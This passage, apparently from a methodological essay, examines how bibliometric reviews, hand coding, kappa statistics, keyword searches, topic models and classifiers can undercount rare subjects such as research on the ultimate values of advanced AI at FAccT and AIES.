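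Only 13% of the items were conference, workshop or symposium reports, so a corpus built only from proceedings would have missed most of them. A corpus without books would have left out Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, which had 2,513 citations, more than all the other items in philosophy and ethics combined. The literature on ultimate values may be less scattered, but it has a similar mix of philosophers and technical researchers, and the review shows how badly a few venues can represent such a subject.

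Preprint archives add papers that no journal has published yet. They also create duplicates, because authors post conference papers there too. PhilSci Archive, which covers the philosophy of science, includes both Travis LaCroix's preprints on value alignment and a paper from FAccT 2021. A researcher who combined the archive with the FAccT proceedings would count that paper twice unless she checked for duplicates.

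Online forums are harder to handle. The EA Forum, for example, belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its *Ethics of artificial intelligence* page lists a 2021 post by Eleos Arete Citrini on the metaethics and normative ethics of aligning very capable AI. Posts on the site don't have to pass peer review and many are short, so counting each one as a paper would inflate the total, but leaving them all out would lose some of the most direct discussion of the values of advanced AI.

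AI developers also write about values, and their writing sometimes has more practical effect than any academic's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the companies want their models to behave. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. Such words appeared in 31 of the company's 180 research publications (17.2%).

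In OpenAI's web articles from 2024, "ethics" appeared 7 times, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "alignment" 40 times. Wilfley and colleagues see this as a sign that OpenAI talks about safety without the vocabulary of academic ethics. A search for "ethic" would therefore miss nearly all of the company's web articles, including any that discuss what its models should value. Even a better search would count a document that sets the values of a widely used model as one item, the same as a blog post.

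### Choosing the denominator

A percentage also depends on which papers researchers include in the total. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis* attributes 286 articles to the United States, which is 18% of the 1,585 papers in its corpus. Its abstract reports the share as 47.59% of all papers on AI and ethics, but that figure is correct only for the roughly 600 papers whose country the database recorded.

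Counting papers from a whole field instead of one conference can have a much larger effect. In the table below, the denominators are real totals, but the topic counts are invented. The third row adds Qiu and colleagues' 6,084 journal articles to the 1,775 conference papers, assuming the two sets don't overlap. The last row uses the 5,193,154 AI publications since 2000 that *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found in Scopus.

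| Denominator | Total papers | Share if all 20 papers on the topic are at FAccT | Share if wider searches find more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 942 | 2.1% | 2.1% (20 papers) |
| FAccT and AIES | 1,775 | 1.1% | 2.5% (45 papers) |
| Both conferences and journal articles | 7,859 | 0.25% | 2.5% (200 papers) |
| All AI research | 5,193,154 | 0.0004% | 0.004% (200 papers) |

In the third column, the share falls because the denominator grows while the number of papers on the topic stays at 20. This happens when someone divides a count from FAccT by the size of the whole field. In the last column, the researchers search for the topic in all the papers they count, and its share of AI ethics hardly changes. Its share of all AI research is still tiny, but the same would be true of almost any topic in ethics.

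The share of AI ethics papers on a topic shows how people in that field divide their effort, while the share of all AI research shows how much of AI's total output the topic represents. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) took the second approach and found that ethics words appeared far less often than popular technical terms in the titles of papers from leading AI conferences. This is some evidence about AI researchers' priorities at the time, but not about whether ethicists preferred fairness to ultimate values.

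The 5.2 million publications counted as "all AI research" also came from a keyword search. Each matched at least one of 203 terms, and more than 1.1 million matched "neural network". *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) covers a larger set of 7,180,635 computer science papers from the open database OpenAlex. It includes only English-language papers dated 1990 to 2025 that have an abstract and computer science as their main topic. An essay on what AI should value could easily have philosophy as its main topic, in which case it would be missing from the denominator even if a researcher had counted it in the numerator.

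The totals also change over time. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) warns that OpenAlex may undercount the latest year because of indexing delays, and that figures for the same year can differ between downloads. An apparent fall in publications on a topic during the latest year may just reflect those delays. The paper also reports that only about 51% of AI publications have a recorded institution.

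### Questions to ask of a corpus

1. Where would the people most likely to write about this topic publish, and does the corpus include those places?
2. If the researchers used a keyword search, what was the exact string, and did it cover full texts, abstracts or only titles?
3. Which languages, years and types of document did they exclude?
4. In a random sample of the records, how many are off topic?
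5. How many well-known papers on the topic did the search miss? For ultimate values, Gabriel's article on fair principles and the one on coherent extrapolated volition would make a good first test.
6. Did anyone remove duplicates, such as a preprint and its published version?
7. When did the researchers download the records, and could someone else repeat the search?
8. What is the denominator, and could every paper in the numerator also appear in it?

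## Coding papers by hand

Once researchers have a corpus, they have to decide what each paper is about. The most direct way is to read it. Two people can classify the same paper differently, so research teams write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for assigning papers to each, and test whether people who use it independently reach the same answers.

### Building and testing a codebook

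Most teams choose some categories before they start reading and add others as they read the papers. A list fixed in advance can leave out topics that nobody expected, and a list drawn only from the papers may not help answer the study's question.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (2026) reviews how human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers use the word "framework." Two researchers separately read 60 randomly chosen papers and noted how each one used the word. The team merged the notes into six codes: create, adapt, validate, review, use and mention. Two coders then studied the definitions and independently coded 90 papers, about 15% of the corpus. They chose the same code 85.6% of the time. One researcher then coded the whole corpus alone and flagged doubtful papers for a second reading. Agreement on those papers was lower, at 73.7%.

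The final counts therefore depend largely on one person's reading. This is common, because having two people read everything doubles the work. For example, *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), which covers AI tools that help people understand computer code, had two researchers code the same 20% sample and then split the other 80% between them.

A code such as "mention" lets coders separate papers that refer to a subject in passing from papers that study it. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, collected 202 papers with "equity," "inequity" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. They labeled the papers that fit none of their main categories "equity discussed briefly." One of these, a study of on-demand work platforms, used the word once, in its abstract. A similar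 label would suit papers that mention the ultimate-value question only in passing.

Rare topics cause trouble even earlier, when the team is still choosing its codes. Suppose three papers in a corpus of 224 are about ultimate values, and the team tests its codebook on a random fifth of the corpus. About half the time, the sample will contain none of the three. The team would then have no reason to add a code for them, and they would probably end up under "other."

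### Cohen's kappa and rare categories

A plain percentage overstates inter-annotator agreement, the agreement between independent coders, because people who assigned labels at random would still agree on some papers. Kappa corrects for this as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 papers and decide whether each one is about fairness. They both say yes to 45 and no to another 45. They disagree about the other ten, with each coder alone in saying yes to five. Observed agreement is 90%. Each coder said yes to half the papers, so if they had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both have said yes to about 25% of the papers and no to another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

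Now suppose they go through the 100 papers again, looking for work on ultimate values. They both say yes to two papers and no to 88, and again disagree about ten.

| | Fairness | Ultimate values |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The coders agree just as often as before, but kappa has fallen from 0.80 to 0.23. Each coder says no to 93 papers, so they would agree on most papers by chance.

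The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. At least one coder picked 12 papers, and they agreed on only two of those. The 90% agreement figure obscures this because it includes 88 easy rejections. The more serious problem is that when there are few positive cases, a difference of one paper can turn a respectable kappa into a poor one. If each coder picks three papers out of 100, kappa is 0.66 when they have two in common, 0.31 when they have one, and slightly below zero when they have none.

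A team counting a rare topic would do better to have two people read every paper that might qualify, and then to publish a list of the papers they disagreed about. In the example, reporting that the two readers agreed on two of 12 papers is more informative than reporting a kappa of 0.23.

An average can also hide poor agreement on a category, because good agreement on the common ones raises the overall figure. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* partly avoided this problem by calculating agreement separately for each set of categories. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two coders, and reported scores from 0.70 to 0.81.

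Researchers describe the same score differently. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* called a kappa of 0.66 on its hardest papers "substantial," while Kim and colleagues called their own 0.66 "moderate." Kim and colleagues didn't measure agreement when they read for new themes, because they wanted to find those themes through discussion. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether another team would have found the same themes.

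### Four years of FAccT

Laufer and colleagues began with the three topics in the FAccT conference's name (fairness, accountability and transparency) and took subtopics from its past calls for papers. After trying this codebook on 20% of the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, they added a fourth topic, "long-term impact." Two of the five researchers then coded the full text of the papers, giving each one every code that applied. Neither the methods section nor the codebook includes a figure for how often the two agreed.

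Each paper could be coded under more than one broad topic, so the shares of papers add up to 169%, an average of about 1.7 topics per paper. Dividing a topic's share by 169% gives its share of all the labels.

| Topic | Share of papers | Share of labels | Commonest subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | 41% | Discrimination between groups |
| Transparency | 26% | 15% | Explainability |
| Accountability | 26% | 15% | Professional codes and standards |
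| Long-term impact | 17% | 10% | Trust and disinformation |
| Other | 31% | 18% | Not reported |

(The label shares total 99% because of rounding.) Fairness has the largest share in both columns, but a majority only in the first. Most FAccT papers dealt with fairness, but many of them also dealt with something else, so the first column doesn't show that most of the conference's attention went to fairness. The second column is only a rough measure of attention, because it gives each topic in a paper equal weight even if one took up twenty pages and the other took up two.

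The 26% for accountability overstates the share of papers on how to regulate AI, because policymaking, governance and regulation was only one of the code's five subtopics. The others were human rights and due process, professional codes and industry standards, auditing and liability, and approaches from historically marginalized perspectives. Laufer and colleagues found that most of the work on accountability was about self-governance. These papers proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it. But the papers they coded end in 2021, before most of today's AI laws, and newer FAccT papers may well cover regulation more.

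The fairness papers were narrow too. Most were about unequal outcomes for different social groups, and only a few were about whether the decision procedure was fair. The available data may be one reason. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 18.7% used one on adults' incomes, 17.3% used one from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and 10.7% used German credit records. Only 23 of the 224 papers had original empirical data.

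### What "long-term impact" meant

The label "long-term impact" sounds like the place to look for work on the future of AI, perhaps including what very capable systems should value. The codebook, in an appendix to the paper, calls the category "long-term/social impact" and lists five subtopics:

- strategic behavior and its consequences
- sequential decisions and interventions
- feedback loops
- polarization
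- trust and disinformation

All five can describe systems already in use. Loan applicants behave strategically when they open extra accounts to raise their credit scores. A feedback loop can arise when police software sends officers to neighborhoods with many past arrests, the officers make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. "Long-term" here mostly means that a system's effects build up over time or spread through society. Nothing in the list is about superintelligence, human extinction or the ultimate aims of AI.

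The headline figure of 17% isn't an estimate of how much FAccT's authors studied advanced AI, because the most common subtopic was trust and disinformation, not AI's long-run future.

If FAccT published a paper on ultimate values, Laufer and colleagues would probably have coded its topic as "other." The subtopics there were privacy and surveillance, human factors, and "other desiderata," and only the last would fit. Their chart breaks down the other four topics but not this one, so readers can't work out from the published results how many papers fell under "other desiderata." They also coded 11.3% of the papers, about 25, as philosophy. That is a rough upper limit if coders would have recognized work on ultimate values as philosophy, but most of those 25 papers could easily have been about the meaning of fairness.

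### What the members said

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 people who had written, reviewed or organized for FAccT. Sixty (6.5%) replied. Three-quarters of them had a background in science or engineering. Among the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian." With so few replies, the results are more useful for generating ideas than for measuring what the community thinks.

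Thirty-six people answered a question about whether FAccT research should address any moral or social values beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. Their suggestions included benevolence, care, dignity, freedom, loyalty, privacy, safety, sustainability and truth. Some wanted more attention to non-Western values, or ways to balance conflicting values.

The questionnaire asked what researchers should study, though several of these replies could also describe what advanced AI should ultimately value. A person who suggested "benevolence" might have wanted papers about whether powerful AI should be benevolent, or wanted companies to treat people better. Still, the replies suggest that some members were interested in a wider range of moral questions than the published papers covered.

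Respondents also rated five research areas. Philosophy, history and culture scored comparatively low on intellectual merit, wider impact and priority for the future. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be because members think philosophers have better places to publish. One respondent blamed FAccT's technical character for a "lack of integration" with philosophers. If these explanations are right, a low count of philosophical papers at FAccT partly reflects where philosophers send their work.

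### Concrete papers and abstract ones

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, also from 2022, Abeba Birhane and six colleagues asked how papers from FAccT and AIES treated the people AI harms. They read the abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion of 526 papers from 2018 to 2021 and coded each paper on three measures.

The first was concreteness. A paper was "concrete" if it discussed ethics in connection with existing technology, particular groups of people or a specific culture, and "abstract" otherwise. The second, disparity, was how far a paper dealt with the unequal effects of AI systems. Its values were strong, medium, weak, "agnostic" (for papers that never mention such effects) and "inadequate" (for papers that handle the subject naively or in a way that could do harm). The third, explicitness, applied only to strong, medium and weak papers and recorded whether they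 named the groups affected.

In Birhane and colleagues' study, two people independently coded 91% of the papers. Their kappas were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.92, far above those in most of the reviews described so far. The study doesn't say whether the coders discussed any papers before these figures were calculated, which can greatly affect kappa. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, three researchers coded a quarter of the papers and reached an average kappa of 0.62, which rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding. Because the later figure reflects the team's ability to reach a consensus, the earlier one is a better guide to how well strangers would agree using the same codebook.

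High agreement also doesn't mean the categories are neutral. One of the papers coded "inadequate" modeled the effects of affirmative action in college admissions and said it did not try to account for past inequity. Birhane and colleagues thought leaving out this history risked making the work "anti-equity." Coders with different politics might have called the same paper a useful simplification, coded it "medium," and also agreed with each other 90% of the time.

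Overall, 52% of the papers were concrete. Forty percent did not mention unequal effects, and another 31% were weak, meaning they mentioned such effects without really engaging with them. When papers named the people affected, race and gender were by far the most common categories.

The papers changed quickly between 2018 and 2021, but nearly all of the change happened at AIES. Across all the conferences, the share of concrete papers rose from 41% to 59%, and the share that were silent on unequal effects fell from 61% to 29%. The combined share of strong and medium papers rose from 12% to 37%.

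| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES: concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| FAccT: concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| AIES: silent on unequal effects | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| FAccT: silent on unequal effects | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

FAccT papers were about as concrete in 2021 as in 2018, and the share of silent papers rose, although the 2018 figure represents only two papers. At AIES, the concrete share fell by 19 points in one year and doubled the next. The figures vary too much over these four years to establish a trend in concreteness. The decline in silent papers at AIES is steadier and more convincing.

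### How the scheme treats work on ultimate values

The codebook lists universal principles, thought experiments and if-then statements among the signs of an abstract paper. Philosophers who write about what advanced AI should value use all of these, and some are hard to avoid because the systems being discussed don't exist yet.

Gabriel's article on fair principles for AI would probably count as abstract, because he looks for principles that people with very different beliefs could accept. The essay arguing that a superintelligent AI should give weight to animals and digital minds probably would too. Unless such papers also discussed how AI systems affect particular people, coders would mark them "agnostic" on disparity and therefore give them no score for explicitness. This would put them at the unfavorable end of the scheme regardless of their quality.

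Some papers on ultimate values could still do well. If an author argued that proposals for AI to follow "humanity's" values really describe the values of rich Western countries, and named the communities left out, coders could reasonably call the paper concrete and strong. The scheme would thus separate papers on the same question by their approach.

The 254 abstract papers also can't be treated as a count of work on ultimate values, because the category included papers that treat fairness mainly as mathematics. A proof about two measures of fair lending and an essay on whether AI should maximize happiness would both count as abstract.

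Birhane and colleagues designed the scheme this way on purpose. First, they worry that Western moral philosophy, which they see as largely speculative, draws AI ethics toward hypothetical questions such as "threats from super-intelligence" while AI systems are already harming people. Their examples of present harm include face recognition that makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men, and automated welfare decisions that hurt the poorest most.

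Their second reason is that universal principles are often less universal than they look. They argue that philosophers in the Western tradition have treated the white Western man as the standard human being and pushed aside Black feminism, care ethics, and African and Asian traditions. A theory presented as universal can then apply one group's assumptions to everyone else.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that abstraction makes harm easier to overlook. If fairness is a number in a table, people whom AI doesn't harm can discuss it comfortably without asking about the institution that uses the system. They found many papers that used or cited the COMPAS data in trying to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most didn't address why police arrest Black people more often, or whether a better prediction would help the people it describes.

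The second argument matters most for research on ultimate values. Anyone who proposes that AI should do what people would want after careful reflection has to decide which people to include and what counts as careful. A philosopher working only from thought experiments could easily get these decisions wrong without noticing.

The argument about priorities is weaker as a reason to avoid the subject altogether. A researcher can agree that today's harms deserve most of the field's effort and still think a few people should work on the values of future systems, particularly if those values would be hard to change later. Birhane and colleagues themselves call theoretical rigor "crucial" and concede that the line between abstract and concrete isn't always clear.

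They also admit that some papers didn't fit their scheme. One was a study of what China's social credit system treats as good and bad behavior. They considered it compelling work on the ethics of algorithms, but had trouble coding it because it didn't follow the usual fairness template. The same could easily happen to a paper on what AI should value.

### How narrowly researchers treat bias, equity and trust

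Newer reviews cover fewer topics in more detail. They show that a large count for "fairness" can come from many papers on a small part of the subject.

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of research on bias in AI systems. Gender was a subject in 79.9% of them, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6%, religion in 19.1% and nationality in 13.2%. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. Caste, stuttering and lesser-known dialects appeared in only a few papers.

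Many of the researchers said they studied gender because labeled data were available, and 114 of the 138 papers mentioned the two-gender limit as a weakness. Papers at FAccT similarly relied on a handful of public datasets. If researchers tend to choose questions for which they have data, they probably write less about what advanced AI should value, which has no obvious dataset. This is an inference that neither review tested.

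Ghosh and Wilson also report that 82% of the papers never defined "bias." This figure depends heavily on their rule that a formula doesn't count as a definition. Of the 155 papers coded as having no definition, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 measured or defined bias only mathematically. If formulas counted, the share without a definition could be as low as 32%. Ghosh and Wilson have a good reason for the stricter rule, because a formula doesn't explain why a difference between groups is wrong. For example, most people would approve of a model that puts older people first for flu shots, even though it treats age groups differently.

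Of the 189 papers, 86.2% introduced a new method or benchmark, but only 10.6% included advice on putting their findings into practice. These results mostly describe technical research. Only 19 of the 727 records that Ghosh and Wilson screened came from FAccT, and AIES was not one of the four venues they chose to search, although the 189 papers include several from AIES.

The review by Kim and colleagues is more informative about AI ethics conferences, because 61 of its 202 papers came from FAccT, AIES and a related conference on algorithms and access. About 40% of those 61 papers defined "equity," compared with 21% of the papers from HCI venues. The definitions conflicted. Some authors defined equity as giving more to people with greater needs, others as matching rewards to contributions, and others as treating everyone the same. A coder who labeled all of these papers "equity" would group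 together incompatible views of justice.

Even careful hand counts contain slips. In Ghosh and Wilson's abstract, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition are from the past five years, but in their introduction the figures are 74 of 136. A table by Kim and colleagues lists 12 papers from AIES and nine from the related conference, but their text reverses these numbers. Such errors are too small to change the conclusions here, but they could matter a lot for a topic with only a few papers.

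*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* comes closest to studying what AI should value. Its coders narrowed 235 papers from AIES and FAccT to 43 that dealt substantially with trustworthiness, and recorded the "intended values" in each, the principles and benefits a system is supposed to achieve. Transparency appeared in 26 papers, fairness in 19 and accountability in 12. Privacy, security and human oversight came next, each in eight or fewer.

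These are mostly requirements for a trustworthy product. A system could be transparent, fair and accountable while pursuing almost any goal, so a list like this leaves open which ultimate values it should have. The review makes the related criticism that researchers concentrate on technical attributes and give too little attention to values such as social justice, environmental sustainability and cultural preservation.

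Safety was also rare, with only three of the 43 papers mentioning it as a dimension of trustworthiness, even though it is part of the international standard that the coders used. Thirty-four of the papers had no explicit method for checking that a system was trustworthy. About a third were normative, meaning they argued about what trustworthiness ought to involve, and the rest were empirical. The sample is small and comes from a search for a single word, so the proportion may be quite different in the rest of the proceedings.

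## Counting with software: keywords, topic models and language models

The ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, far more than a team of coders could read. Software can sort that many quickly and applies the same rule to every paper, which people often fail to do when they are tired. But it also repeats any mistake in the rule across thousands of papers.

### Counting keywords

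The simplest method is to list keywords, search titles or abstracts for them, and count the papers that match. In 2018, *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* applied this method to 110,108 titles from conferences and journals in AI, robotics and computing. Its 28 keywords included "moral," "privacy," "racist," "fooling" and "unemployment." The researchers dropped "control" because robotics papers often discuss control systems, and "social" because it mostly appeared in "social networks." They then removed by hand any papers that used a keyword in an unrelated sense.

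At the leading AI and robotics conferences, matches never exceeded about 12 per 1,000 titles in any five-year period. In computing journals, they reached about 80 per 1,000. These figures are low partly because the list omitted "fairness," "transparency" and "discrimination," and included "bias" only in the phrase "machine bias." A well-known 2016 paper on fair classification, "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning," has none of the 28 words in its title.

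Titles also leave out most of the keywords in abstracts. An ethics keyword in a paper's abstract appeared in its title only 11.5% of the time, and a technical keyword only 8.7%. Because title searches miss technical words more often, the researchers argued that searching abstracts would have widened the gap between the two. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the field today, because the data stop before most of the growth in AI ethics.

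The newest large keyword count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI. By this count, "responsible AI" papers at FAccT, AIES and four general AI conferences rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025.

| Theme | Papers in 2025 | Share of the 1,521 papers | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 | 42% | 23% |
| Fairness and bias | 462 | 30% | 13% |
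| Transparency and explainability | 405 | 27% | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 | 16% | 33% |

The shares add up to 115% because a paper can match several themes. None of the four themes covers regulation in general or what AI should value, and Stanford HAI notes that the list is not exhaustive.

Most of the papers counted in the table come from general AI conferences, where work on security is common, so the table doesn't show that AI ethics researchers now care more about safety than about fairness. The keywords matched 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, the two AI ethics conferences. *Whose Safety?* found 206 and 238 papers at these conferences in 2025. At those rates, they would account for about 270 of the papers in the table, less than a fifth of the total.

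The same two percentages also help check the keywords. Almost any FAccT or AIES paper should count as responsible AI, given the conferences' purpose, so the keyword list seems to miss a third of the relevant papers at one conference and nearly half at the other. Papers on law, labor and moral philosophy are probably overrepresented among those missed, because no theme was designed to cover them.

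### One word, several meanings

A search for "alignment" at a machine learning conference will find papers on value alignment, but also on lining up two photographs of the same scene, matching words in a sentence with their translations, and comparing strands of DNA. A search for "fair" will find papers that mention fair coins or a "fair comparison" with a rival method, and it will also find "affairs" if it matches parts of words. It will miss a paper on racial gaps in lending that uses only the word "disparities."

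A longer list of words doesn't solve the problem. Laufer and colleagues searched FAccT papers for words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists built to detect five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Positive words about fairness made up 35% of the 48,473 matches, but words for loyalty made up 19% and words for respecting authority 18%. If these matches reflected moral concerns, the shares for loyalty and authority would be surprising, because conservatives tend to stress those values more than liberals do and the conference has few conservatives.

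The most common "loyalty" words included "group" and "community," and the most common "authority" words included "order" and "protect." Laufer and colleagues concluded that FAccT authors were probably using these words to discuss fairness, for instance in writing about groups that the law protects. Publishing the percentages without checking the words would have badly misrepresented the conference's values.

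### How a topic model works

A keyword search finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A topic model groups words or documents without any categories in advance. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. One common version works like this:

1. The researcher removes numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the," and reduces each document to a count of the remaining words. Their order no longer matters.
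2. She chooses the number of topics, say 20.
3. The software assigns every word in every document to one of the 20 topics at random.
4. It then goes through the words one by one and reassigns each, with a probability proportional to a score for each topic.
5. After thousands of rounds, the assignments settle down. Each topic now has its typical words, and each document its own mix of topics.
6. The researcher reads the typical words and documents and gives each topic a name.

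The score in step 4 is:

score = (words in this document already in the topic + α) × (copies of this word already in the topic + β) ÷ (all words in the topic + Vβ)

Here V is the number of different words in the corpus, and α and β are small positive numbers that keep every score above zero. Suppose the word is "parity," and 60 of the other words in the paper currently belong to topic A and 10 to topic B. If "parity" makes up 2% of the words in topic A and 0.1% of those in topic B, the scores are roughly 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The software is 120 times as likely to put "parity" in topic A as in topic B. It uses only information about which words tend to occur in the same documents, not what "parity" means.

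### Twenty-two topics at FAccT

Laufer and colleagues ran LDA on the 186 full-length papers from FAccT's first four years, alongside the hand coding that found fairness in 69% of papers. They split the papers into 7,149 pieces of about 200 words each. They tried models with 19 to 23 topics and chose the one with 22 because its topics looked best when they checked them.

The chart leaves out one of the 22 topics, a group of words like "may," "should" and "possibly" that scientists use to express uncertainty. The topic was so common that it obscured the others. Removing it was sensible, but "should" also expresses what ought to be done. LDA cannot distinguish "the error should be small" from "AI should benefit everyone," so the omission may have excluded some moral arguments too.

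Four of the remaining 21 topics were about fairness, and Laufer and colleagues called them fairness/algorithm, fairness/optimization, fairness/sensitive-attributes and fairness/representation. The optimization topic featured words such as "optimal" and "cost," and the sensitive-attributes topic "protected" and "attribute." Fairness and machine learning dominated, but accountability grew every year, and work on law, social science and ethics also increased.

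The four fairness topics out of 21 are better evidence that FAccT's authors approached fairness in several distinct ways than of how much they wrote about it. They don't mean that fairness took up 19% of the conference, because topics differ in size and the software might have merged two of the four if it had been set to produce fewer topics.

LDA may also produce no topic for ultimate values even if some papers discuss them. Suppose three of the 186 papers were about what advanced AI should value. They would account for about 115 of the 7,149 pieces of text, or 1.6%, while an average topic accounts for 4.5%. With only 22 topics available, LDA can usually describe the corpus better by splitting a common subject into four topics than by giving three papers a topic of their own.

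The topic model would still have to assign the words in those three papers to topics. "Moral" was among the sample words for fairness/representation, whose most typical paper was a legal study of fairness in European data protection law. "Welfare" and "utility" belonged to a topic on the welfare of social groups. The model would probably represent an essay on whether AI should maximize welfare as a mixture of these topics, and a reader of the chart would not know the essay was there.

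### Mapping citations

Papers on the same subject tend to cite each other even when they use different words, so Laufer and colleagues also built a network of FAccT papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They divided it into communities with the Louvain method, which looks for groups of papers that cite each other more than they would by chance.

The method starts with every paper in a community of its own. It moves a paper into a neighbor's community whenever this raises a score called modularity, and continues until no move helps. Then it treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. Modularity is the share of links that fall within communities, minus the share that would do so if the links were random:

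Q = (1/2m) Σ [A − k₁k₂/2m]

The sum runs over all pairs of papers in the same community, counting each pair in both orders. A is 1 if the two papers are linked and 0 if they aren't, k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of links, and m is the number of links in the network. In a network of six papers, for example, there might be two groups of three, with every paper linked to the other two in its group and a single link joining the groups. Six of the seven links (86%) then fall within a group, compared with 50% expected by chance, so modularity is 0.36. If all six papers formed one community, both figures would be 100% and modularity would be zero.

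Laufer and colleagues used a version that also accounts for who cites whom. A famous paper citing an obscure one is stronger evidence that the two share a subject than the reverse, since people cite famous papers for many reasons. Neither of the two citation databases they used was complete, so they ran the analysis on both and got very similar results.

One of the largest communities combined fairness and machine learning. Others among the ten largest dealt with explainability, privacy and security, recommender systems, racial disparities, and bias in image recognition. Social science, ethics and accountability all fell into one large community, which Laufer and colleagues call a "catch-all." Any philosophical work on ultimate values would most likely be there too.

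The size of a community is a poor measure of FAccT's interest in a subject, because the network includes papers published elsewhere. The most cited paper in the recommender systems community, for example, appeared in a computing magazine in 2009, nine years before FAccT existed. The Louvain method also tends to merge small communities in large networks, so it is no better than LDA at detecting a rare subject.

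### BERTopic and the choice of tool

BERTopic, a newer kind of topic model, first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words. The software then compresses each list to a handful of numbers and looks for dense clusters of texts. Each cluster becomes a topic, and the software treats texts outside every cluster as noise. Finally, it picks out the words most typical of each topic.

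Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* that LDA did better than BERTopic, even though BERTopic uses embeddings, which reflect context. They collected 6,520 articles on AI that mention "bias" and compared the two tools on coherence, which is how well a topic's main words belong together, and on diversity, which is the share of main words that don't repeat across topics.

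| | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Diversity | 0.95 | 0.72 |

This is a very large difference for the same articles, and a team that had tried only BERTopic could have described the field quite differently. It doesn't prove that LDA is better in general, because the test may favor LDA. Common coherence measures reward words that often occur together, which are also the words LDA groups into topics. A high score also doesn't mean that the topics answer the researcher's question.

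LDA also had problems with unstable and incoherent topics. Jarrahi and colleagues used a statistical criterion to set the number of topics at 39, then ran the model three times and found that only 24 topics appeared in every run. The other 15 depended on the random starting point, and a team that ran the model once could easily have reported them as findings. They then removed six more topics that were incoherent or irrelevant, which left 18.

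Even the order of those 18 topics depends on how one counts. "AI ethical issues" ranked second by total weight across all articles. When each article was counted only under its main topic, it ranked fourth, behind domain adaptation, bias shift and predictive modeling.

"Bias" has several meanings across the 18 topics. Three topics concern social and ethical questions, including discrimination. In another, bias means uneven brightness in a brain scan, and in articles on neural networks, a bias is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Jarrahi and colleagues see these differences as a sign that AI researchers lack a shared understanding of bias. They may well be right about work on biased data, but specialists who correct brightness in brain scans use the word for something else, which doesn't imply that they have a different view of discrimination.

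BERTopic also makes the problem with rare topics easy to see, because the researcher sets a minimum topic size. In the study of societal research described below, the minimum was 300 sentences. If each paper on ultimate values contributed 20 sentences, it would take at least 15 such papers to form a topic, and their sentences would need to be similar enough to be grouped together. With fewer papers, the software would treat the sentences as noise or put them in a larger, related topic. Lowering the minimum might help, but it would also produce many tiny topics for someone to read through.

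### Training a classifier

A researcher who knows what she is looking for can label some examples by hand. The software learns which features separate one label from the other, then labels everything else.

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained a classifier to find out how many of 101,919 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024 dealt with "societal" matters. They defined these as ethical values such as fairness and safety, or topics such as healthcare and misinformation. Two research assistants labeled 1,002 sentences, and one of the three researchers settled disagreements. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

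The classifier labeled 94% of the test sentences correctly. Its F1 score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are societal, with recall, the share of societal sentences that are flagged.

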